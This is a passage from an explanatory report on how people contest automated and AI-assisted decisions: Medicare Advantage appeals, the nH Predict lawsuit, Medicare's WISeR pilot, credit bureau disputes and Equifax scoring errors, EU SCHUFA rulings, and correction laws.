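Appeals thus reversed about 380,000 denials and left about 3.7 million in place. If every appeal had succeeded, the share of denials reversed would have risen only to 11.5%. Twice as many appeals with the same success rate would have raised it to 18.6%. As with the agency that cut its appeal time from eight weeks to four, the outcome depended mostly on how many people never appealed.

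The 9.3% is a share of all denials, many of which are correct. It would match the share of wrong denials that get corrected only if people who were wrongly denied appealed and won at the same rate as everyone else, which is unlikely.

KFF found that the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health among insurers, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. Its appeal rate may be low because doctors there settle disagreements before a formal denial, or because they are less willing to challenge an organization they work so closely with. Elderly patients often depend on a doctor's office to file the appeal, so the office's habits probably affect appeal rates as much as the patients' do.

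Denials may have become more common since 2024. 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports a newer KFF analysis that found insurers in these three programs denied 12% to 18% of standard requests in 2025. The newer range leaves out urgent requests, which could explain part of the difference.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

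The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so the share of all denials that are wrong may not be 80.7%. The table shows two imaginary insurers that each deny 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 115 of the denials at each, and the reviewers always decide correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 93 | 93 |
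| Correct denials that patients appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Reversal rate | 81% | 81% |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 46.5% | 11.6% |

Both insurers would report the same appeal and reversal rates as Medicare Advantage as a whole, though Insurer B makes four times as many errors. Patients at Insurer A are much more likely to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one, while those at Insurer B are about equally likely to appeal either.

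A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The patient still had to wait, but the cause may have been the doctor's incomplete paperwork.

Finding the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did something close to this for a 2022 report, in which experts re-examined a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In Michigan, 92% of appeals against the unemployment agency's fraud findings succeeded, and when the agency reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed, it reversed about 70%. High reversal rates on appeal have therefore occurred both where the error rate was fairly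 low and where it was very high.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. An insurer that loses four out of five appeals but doesn't review the denials that weren't appealed is choosing not to find out which of the two imaginary insurers it resembles.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

People have mixed up these two rates when discussing the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses the tool to forecast how long a patient like Walter will stay in a nursing facility, based on the records of about six million earlier patients. Many posts and articles give it a "90% error rate." *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the number to the complaint, which bases it on the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients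 appeal. Together, the two figures imply that appeals reverse fewer than one denial in 500 (0.002 × 0.90 = 0.0018).

The 0.2% figure is hard to reconcile with KFF's 11.5%. It probably understates how often Medicare Advantage patients appeal, because it matches a figure KFF once published for a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

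UnitedHealth Group replies that the tool does not deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. When they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, called the tool a guide for planning care and said the suit has no merit, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

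Even by the company's own description, though, the tool could affect denials. Coordinators use its forecasts to help set the date on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. A forecast of 17 days could prompt a review on day 15 instead of day 25, and a physician can end coverage only after someone sends the case for review. A target tied to the forecast would add pressure to end coverage at that point. This would make a denial more likely, but not in itself wrong.

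The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) should produce more evidence on this. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017, including those on how it designed the nH Predict tool and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool's effect on that increase is unclear because naviHealth took over the review process at the same time.

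The case will not settle how many denials were wrong. In February 2025 another judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. By August 2026 the two sides were also arguing about whether the company could add a late defense, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) calls for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the suit began and more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended.

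### Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, covering treatments it considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government.

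Several of the early failures happened at the first two steps of an appeal. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that Medicare's administrators sent warning letters to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no letters at all. In Washington state, some letters were blank or incomplete, so patients and doctors had no explanation to dispute. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems. According to EFF, the records also include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. They show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

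The next obstacle is that an appeal can be filed only after the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Someone has to risk the cost of the treatment before an appeal can begin. The doctor can instead resubmit the request with more evidence, which is safer but won't help if the reviewer has misread the rules.

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they turn down a request. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, from the agency that runs Medicare, says they earn nothing for a denial that is later overturned on resubmission or appeal. This is a sensible safeguard, but its strength depends on how many people appeal. In 2022, the last year for which KFF has the data, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded:

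0.064 × 0.287 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

At those rates, appeals would cost a company its fee on fewer than one denial in 50. Resubmissions would raise that share, perhaps by a lot. Poor scores for quality also reduce a company's payments, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report on early results, in which the Texas company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first stage, catching possible errors before they became final denials.

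The pilot seems to be reducing the treatments it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the program did not change significantly. The program was meant to have this effect if most of the treatments avoided would have done patients little good, but the study cannot show how many of the patients who went without would have benefited. Hanson also describes an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

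In a June 2026 letter, a group of lawmakers asked for appeal rates and average waiting times in each state (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Even those figures would leave out patients who gave up after a denial and patients whose doctors stopped proposing the treatment.

### Waiting for a tribunal

*Appeal latency* is the time from when someone files a challenge until a decision on it takes effect. Health insurance appeals usually take days or weeks, but appeals to a benefit tribunal often take months.

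| Appeal | Typical wait | Payment in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| UK social security tribunal | Somewhat over six months in 2024–25 | Usually the reduced amount, or nothing if the benefit has stopped |
| US Social Security disability hearing | 342 days on average in fiscal 2024 | Nothing for new applicants; some existing recipients can keep their payments |
| US unemployment insurance, first appeal | Federal standard: 60% decided within 30 days and 80% within 45 | Nothing for a worker whose claim the state has refused |

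The British figure comes from the Ministry of Justice's tribunal statistics and the 342 days from the US Social Security Administration. Neither includes the wait for a reconsideration, which British claimants generally have to request from the benefits department before going to the tribunal. Most American disability applicants must also request one, which can add several months. The unemployment figures are a target that states often miss. Nevada, for example, turned to generative AI because it had a backlog of 40,000 appeals.

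Continued payment during an appeal matters most to people with no savings. If the agency decides that an American receiving disability benefits is now healthy enough to work, the recipient has ten days after receiving the notice to ask for payments to continue during the appeal. The recipient may have to repay the money if the appeal fails. That risk deters some people, and the ten days can pass before they find advice. In unemployment insurance, a worker who wins the first decision keeps getting paid while the employer appeals, but a worker who is refused, even wrongly, gets nothing until a later decision reverses the refusal.

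British tribunals find for the claimant in about 60% of the social security cases they hear, and the department then pays the money it owed. Back payment repairs much of the loss if the claimant was able to borrow in the meantime. It works less well in medicine. If a patient goes home without therapy and wins an appeal a month later, the insurer can refund what he spent, but he may have lost the weeks in which exercise would have helped him most. A 30-day limit for deciding appeals can therefore be too long for a patient, even though a benefit claimant might welcome it.

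### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

A faster tribunal doesn't help people who can't tell what was wrong with the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), defines *contestability* as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. The paper contrasts this with *recourse*, which means advice on how to get a better result next time. If a hiring program rejects an applicant and the company tells her that one more internship would have got her an interview, she has recourse, because she can go and find an internship. But the advice assumes that the rejection was correct, and it gives her no reason to ask the company to withdraw it.

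The internship advice is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. These explanations are popular because software can generate them easily without revealing how a model works, and almost anyone can understand them. Huang and Grote argue that they are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

Walter's case shows why. Two statements about the decision could both be true:

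- Coverage would have continued if you had been unable to climb stairs alone.
- Coverage would have continued if you had needed intravenous antibiotics.

He would see immediately from the first that his file is wrong, but would learn from the second only that he isn't sick enough. A program that looks for the smallest change might produce either one, depending on how it measures the size of a change, and it can't detect which recorded facts are false.

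Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to the facts of their case and see how each would affect the result. Walter could ask what the result would be if he couldn't manage stairs, and if it changed, he would know which evidence to get. This seems useful for people who already suspect a particular mistake. Someone with no idea what is in the file could use up all the attempts without finding the mistake, and would do better with a list of the facts the institution relied on.

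Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the argument more precise. Suppose an insurer commits itself to paying for anyone whose probability of needing facility care is above some threshold *τ*. If *x* stands for the true facts about a patient, the correct decision under the insurer's own rule is to

pay if P(needs care | *x*) > *τ*.

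In practice, the insurer relies on a model's estimate of the probability and on the facts in its records. Either can be inaccurate and lead to a wrong decision.

Explanations are weak evidence of either fault, even when they reveal something odd. The model might stop coverage for Walter, who can walk 50 meters, but continue it for a nearly identical patient who can walk 49. Walter could argue that one of the decisions must be wrong, but the error could be the other patient's approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that common explanation methods can at most show that there is an error somewhere among a person's case and similar ones, which is not enough to overturn the decision in that person's case.

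They identify three kinds of evidence that should be enough, by the decision maker's own standards.

**Incorrect input data.** The model puts Walter's probability of needing facility care at 35% with the wrong entry about stairs and 70% with the correct one. If the threshold is 50%, the insurer's own rule now requires it to pay, and Walter doesn't have to dispute the rule or the model. If the corrected figure were only 45%, the insurer should still fix the record, but the denial would stand.

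**Evidence the model left out**

Walter's surgeon may have told him to put no weight on the leg for six weeks. If the model has no input for such an instruction, its estimate can be reasonable given the data it uses and still be wrong about him.

The insurer might have trained another model that was just as accurate overall but would have approved Walter's stay. If so, the denial depends on an arbitrary choice between the two models.

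Incorrect data is probably the most useful ground for appeal, because the affected person often has the proof, as Dana did with the payslips. Disagreement between models is the least useful ground for someone acting alone, since a patient can't train another model for comparison. If institutions accepted this ground, they would need a rule for borderline cases, where good models will often disagree.

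A person can use the first ground only if they can see the values used in the decision, including any that the system calculated. A Robodebt recipient who saw only the annual total, not the fortnightly figure derived from it, would have found nothing to dispute.

The three grounds also don't cover every fault. A computer cancelled the Australian job seekers' payments without the discretion the law required, but their records may have been accurate. Huang and Grote's broader definition fits that case better because it includes any information that justifies revoking the decision.

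The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it also entitles them to some of this evidence. People may not be able to get it before the deadline to appeal, which can be a month or a day. Lenders and credit bureaus have their own procedures for disputing wrong data.

### How challenges to AI systems end

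Formal appeals are only one way to challenge a system. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Besides appealing, people complained to regulators, sued, went on strike, petitioned and campaigned in the press. One researcher coded the cases and built a timeline of each from news reports, official statements and court documents. Two others each checked half of the cases.

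The paper sorts the results of challenges into four types: restitution for individuals, changes to the system itself, wider changes in policy, and little or no resolution. Success was often partial, limited in scope or reversible. Each challenge typically led to a response from the institution, which led to another challenge. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, restricted how people could object, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed. Robodebt's managers did several of these things when they cancelled the debts of people who sued but kept averaging everyone else's income.

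The 43 cases cannot show how often challenges succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases and stopped adding more when new ones revealed no new patterns. A patient who wrote two letters to an insurer and gave up would not appear. Publicity tends to help a challenge, so the typical challenge is probably less successful than these.

Pi and colleagues found that challenges depended on several conditions at once, including a visible harm that people could trace to the system, allies, a practical alternative for the institution, and a regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. European regulators fined the face recognition company Clearview AI, but it did not comply, and it has no offices or assets in the EU for them to seize. The researchers advise campaigners to frame complaints around procedural rights instead of only arguing about the technology, and to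 keep pressing after a victory, because an institution may not carry out a change it has agreed to.

One of the quickest successes was in Britain in August 2020, when students got the government to withdraw an algorithm that had helped set their A-level grades, which decide university places. The withdrawal came four days after the results. Hundreds of thousands of students had got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Patients like Walter get their notices one at a time, and most never meet anyone else who got one.

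## Credit files and the legal duty to correct

Congress first required American credit bureaus to investigate disputed entries in 1970, within "a reasonable period of time," and changed this to 30 days in 1996. If the lender that reported a disputed entry does not confirm it in time, the bureau has to delete it. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the department could treat a recipient's failure to answer a letter as proof of a debt.

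### From a lender's record to a refused mortgage

Suppose Marcus pays off a credit card in March, but the card company's computer keeps listing $1,800 as overdue. Every month the company sends its customers' balances to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three nationwide credit bureaus, which keep files on most American adults. Each bureau adds the false debt to Marcus's file. A formula turns the file into a credit score, which estimates how likely he is to repay a loan. In June a mortgage lender buys the score and turns him down.

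Neither the mortgage lender nor the bureaus have seen the card company's records. The three files match because they all repeat one mistake, as the copies of Ravi's diabetes diagnosis did, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Marcus at least gets a warning, since a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so. The notice must explain that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate in it, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

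### How a dispute works

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets the deadlines. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes how Equifax handled each step.

1. Complaint. Marcus tells a bureau that the debt is wrong and attaches a letter from the card company confirming that he paid.
2. Coded message. The bureau has five business days to notify the card company and pass on all relevant information. It uses e-OSCAR, a platform that the bureaus own jointly. The form has one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, sometimes a line of text, and any documents.
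3. Reply. The card company answers with a two-digit code that confirms the entry, changes it or deletes it.
4. Decision. Within 30 days of the complaint, the bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. The bureau can take up to 15 more days if Marcus sends further evidence in the meantime.
5. Notice. The bureau has five business days to send Marcus the result and a revised report. If the entry stays, he can add a short statement of his side.
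6. Protection against reinsertion. The bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the company that supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate. It must then tell Marcus within five business days.

The procedure is weaker at correcting copies of the error. The bureaus must run a system that lets a lender report a correction to all of them. But a bureau has to tell a past buyer of the report about the correction only if Marcus asks and names the buyer. This applies only to purchases in the past six months, or two years for an employer. The procedure doesn't require the mortgage lender to reconsider, so Marcus may have to apply again at whatever interest rate is available then.

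Deleting entries that a lender can't verify can also remove true ones, such as when the lender has lost its paperwork, and the next lender will then underestimate the borrower's risk. Some businesses take advantage of this by disputing accurate debts. Bureaus may dismiss a dispute as frivolous, which limits the abuse but can also shut out someone whose first dispute the bureau handled badly.

### How often disputes fix the file

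The best-known measurement of credit report errors comes from a 2012 FTC study, in which 1,001 volunteers went through their reports with an expert's help. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013), 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms on loans or insurance. The FTC explained at the time that researchers compared the volunteers' reports from before and after they disputed the errors. One in five volunteers had an error that a bureau corrected.

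The study counted an error as confirmed only when a bureau changed the report, so it relied partly on the process it was evaluating. If a bureau upheld a false debt, the study could not confirm the error. In 2015 the FTC therefore published a follow-up on people whose disputes had not been resolved in their favor. Of the 121 it surveyed, 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Nobody established how many were right. If someone with a real error gave up, it would stay on their report until it became too old to include, which takes seven years for most negative entries.

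A false entry can survive a dispute because of flaws in how the credit bureau handles it. In the 2025 order, the CFPB found that Equifax, which handles about 765,000 disputes a month, had used a flawed process since at least October 2017. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting the findings.

Information was lost at the first step. People who complained online could choose from fewer than a quarter of the available dispute codes, with little guidance. Equifax's agents did not review most of the documents that people uploaded, although company policy required them to. They could also reject a reliable document because it showed only part of an account number. The bureau might therefore have made its decision without considering Marcus's letter.

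Equifax then accepted the lender's answer without review in the vast majority of cases, even when Equifax held evidence that contradicted it. If the card company checks Marcus's complaint against the same computer record that caused it, the company will confirm the debt. The dispute adds a second check but no new evidence, the same weakness as having three officers look at one screen.

The order describes several ways in which errors lasted longer or came back:

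- When someone sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later ones were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no good way to tell whether the person was complaining again because it had failed to fix the problem.
- Its software blocked a deleted debt from returning only if the new entry matched the old one almost exactly. If a lender sold the debt to a collector, the same false debt could reappear under the collector's name.
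- Some letters told people both that the disputed information was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. Another 250,000 or so told people that an investigation was still under way when it had finished.

The order does not give the share of disputes that Equifax mishandled, and many of its findings cover only "some instances." The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, less than $2 for each dispute the company handles in a year. That is probably too little to make careful investigation cheaper than paying the fine, but the order also requires Equifax to check lenders' replies for contradictions, look at past disputes before rejecting a repeat, and keep a searchable record of each dispute for three years. The CFPB had sued Experian two weeks earlier over what it called "sham investigations," according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Paying $15 Million For Consumer Dispute Failures*.

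### Millions of complaints, some of them written by AI

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, more than 37 times as many as in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies closed 40% of the complaints sent to them by giving non-monetary relief, such as a correction, and 51% by giving only an explanation.

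These numbers can't be read as an error rate, because one person can file separate complaints about a lender and all three bureaus over a single mistake. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the regulator attributes much of the growth to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that act for individuals.

The bureaus' own records are also inconsistent. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people who complained about incorrect information or failed investigations said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. In 2024 and early 2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually confirmed it at least as often as consumers reported it. The gap more likely comes from how each bureau records or reports earlier disputes than from differences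 in how truthful the consumers are. By mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond, close to the 60-day limit.

AI makes it easier to complain, both for people with real errors and for people who want to remove accurate debts. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) says the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that the regulator has acknowledged this is a problem when people draft complaints with ChatGPT. Two strangers with real errors may get similar wording from the same chatbot, while a credit repair firm can tell its AI to vary the wording, so such a filter may be more likely to catch honest people than determined abusers.

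The bureaus' automation in the Equifax order is an older kind that uses numeric codes and matching rules. A language model could detect that the card company's reply contradicts Marcus's letter, but this would help only if the bureau then acted on the contradiction instead of accepting the reply.

The regulator has responded by making complaints harder to file. On 4 February 2026, it began warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they had first disputed the error with the credit bureau (National Consumer Law Center, *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints*, 2026). They must then wait up to 45 days before going to the regulator, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). In a July letter, the Office of Senator Andy Kim (2026) argues that these and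 later changes weaken the complaint program.

The CFPB says some people were using complaints to get around the legal dispute process. This concern has some basis in the statute, which requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who appear to have used that process already. But someone who waits 45 days for the dispute process and then 60 days for a reply to a complaint has waited 15 weeks, and the reply may only repeat the lender's answer.

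### The 2022 Equifax fault

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The CFPB found that the company had put test code into the live system. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one.

Suppose a formula lowers the score of anyone who has applied for credit in the past month, and Joan last applied on 20 February. By 1 April, that application should no longer lower her score, but it still will if the program always counts back from 1 March.

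Equifax (2022) says it fixed the problem on 6 April, while the regulator's order gives 8 April. Either way, the fault lasted about three weeks. That figure covers both detection and containment because the company has not published when staff noticed the fault. Even the shortest-lived fault in Australia's job-seeker penalties lasted about seven months. Equifax had the advantage of running the faulty code itself, so it could change the code without a new law or a court ruling.

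A short fault in a busy system can still affect many people. Fannie Mae (2022), the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, said about 12% of the scores issued in those weeks might be wrong. Equifax later found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. In August 2022 it had said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. That number probably includes scores that were too high, which nobody has much reason to report.

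Correcting the scores was relatively easy, because Equifax could run the repaired code on the same data and compare the results, but telling people took longer. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), citing an industry source, reports that lenders first heard about the fault around 20 May, six weeks after the fix, and that Equifax was not notifying consumers. On 5 August a group of lawmakers asked the company why it had not notified consumers, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022).

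The ordinary dispute process would not have helped Joan. Equifax maintains that the fault never changed the information in credit reports, so she could have checked her whole report without finding a mistake. The error was in the credit score calculated from the report, just as Robodebt's error was in the fortnightly average it calculated from a correct annual total.

Lenders had little obligation to review old decisions. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to lenders, said they did not have to reassess loans because of the fault and that a wrong score would not make a loan ineligible. Fannie Mae would recalculate its own risk-based fees from the corrected scores, and lenders had until the end of March 2023 to send some of the corrections. These terms protected borrowers whose scores had been too high but did not help applicants whom a lender had wrongly refused, because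 they had no loan to correct. Equifax advised people who suspected a wrong decision to contact the lender themselves.

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, while denying wrongdoing. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the settlement covers about four million people. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to Kiplinger, so the first payments will come almost five years after the fault, which lasted three weeks.

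The fund works out at $25 a person before lawyers' fees and other costs, though only people who file a claim will share it. If fees and costs took a third and one person in ten claimed, each claimant would get about $167. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers anyone for whom Equifax reported an altered credit score or score input. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) quotes the lawyers as saying that all valid claims will be treated the same. Someone who lost a mortgage will therefore receive as much as someone whose score moved by a point. Equal shares avoid the individual assessments that delayed repayment in Australia, but they leave the worst losses mostly uncompensated.

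Another Equifax coding error from the same month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files and took longer to clean up. The company fixed the code on 12 April 2022 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 more, some dating back to January 2020. Bureaus calculate scores afresh for each request, but a duplicate debt stays in the file until someone removes it.

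### Two European rulings on credit scores

In Europe, people have had trouble establishing who is responsible for a credit score. A bank refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave the applicant a low score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data that the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number.

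The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The credit bureau then needs a legal basis for its automated scoring, and where the law allows such scoring, people generally have the right to ask for human review and contest the result. The ruling does not ban credit scores, and its effect depends on how heavily a lender relies on them, which an applicant will find hard to prove.

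The court issued a second SCHUFA ruling that day, on how long a bureau may keep an accurate record. Germany's public insolvency register deletes the entry for a person's release from remaining debts after six months, but SCHUFA had copied such entries and kept them for three years. The court held that a private bureau may not keep them longer than the public register does. Otherwise the copy would defeat the purpose of deleting the original, which is to let people start again.

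In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the result properly, but the customer still did not get a satisfactory answer. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

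The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, poor at exposing mistakes. The company's duty to say which data it used is more useful for correcting errors, but the information has to arrive in time. This customer was still in court more than five years after the first judgment.

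### Deadlines and earlier recipients

The table compares the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Who must act | Deadline | Must earlier recipients be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reporting law | Credit bureau | 30 days, or up to 45 | Only those the person names, within time limits |
| EU GDPR | Any organization that controls the data | Without undue delay; one month to respond, or three for complex requests | Yes, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
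| UK GDPR | Same as in the EU | Same as in the EU | Same as in the EU |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | Health provider or insurer | 60 days, or up to 90 | Reasonable efforts to tell those the person names and those known to rely on the data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Company that supplies the system | Immediately, once it has reason to think the system breaks the rules | It must tell the organizations using the system, but not everyone affected |

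American credit law has the firmest deadline, but European law does more to correct copies of a report that have already been sent out. Under the GDPR, a credit bureau must pass a correction on to everyone who received the report, so the consumer does not need to know who bought it. The bureau must also name the recipients if the consumer asks. Consumers can demand that the bureau restrict its use of a disputed entry while it checks the facts, whereas an American bureau can keep reporting the debt during its investigation. The European duty to pass on corrections depends on the bureau having kept a list of recipients, though, and the exception for "disproportionate effort" gives a bureau with poor records an excuse not to notify them.

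Under the American health rule, a hospital that accepts a correction, which the rule calls an "amendment," generally attaches or links it to the old entry and doesn't have to erase anything. The hospital can also refuse to amend information that another provider created, unless that provider is no longer available. A patient whose false diagnosis had spread through copied notes might therefore have to go back to the doctor who first wrote it.

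The AI Act deals with faulty systems rather than individual records. A supplier that discovers a fault in a high-risk system, such as one that scores borrowers or assesses benefit claims, has to repair, disable, withdraw or recall it. This rule comes closer than the other laws to requiring that a systematic error be stopped, but it does not require anyone to reopen past decisions. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

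These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so people probably can't rely on the right yet.

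Britain now allows more automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally let a computer make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits when it uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human review and a way to contest it. The act counts a decision as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so having someone click "confirm" should not be enough to avoid these safeguards. The older duties to correct data and tell recipients about corrections still apply.

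US law gives people no general right to appeal a decision that a company makes with AI. Lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, whatever software they use, and health insurance appeals have their own deadlines, which Walter faced. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to adopt safeguards for high-impact AI, including human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It does not cover private companies or state benefit agencies such as Michigan's.

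Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that was to start in February 2026. Legislators delayed it until June, then replaced it with a version due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new version will let people correct wrong personal data used in an unfavorable decision and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. California's rules for businesses that already use automated decision-making start the same day. They generally let people opt out of automated decision-making for significant decisions, unless the business instead offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

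## Designing systems whose mistakes are easy to reverse

Legal duties to correct a decision mostly apply after it has already done some damage, and the system's design determines how much. A wrong output does less damage if the system waits for a reply before acting than if it acts at once. *Reversibility* means how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo a decision and its consequences.

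HMRC, the British tax authority, ran the same check on child benefit in three versions, which makes it possible to compare designs.

### One check in three versions

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used travel records to try to find families who were still being paid after moving abroad.

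The Home Office, the British interior ministry, compared lists of claimants with airline data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff, not software, then opened the enquiries and stopped the payments. Most lessons from this data-matching case concern what an institution does with a list of suspects, so they should also apply to lists from machine-learned models.

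| | Pilot | First rollout | Second rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2024 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Check for UK wages in payroll records | Before the enquiry | Moved to the end | Before the enquiry |
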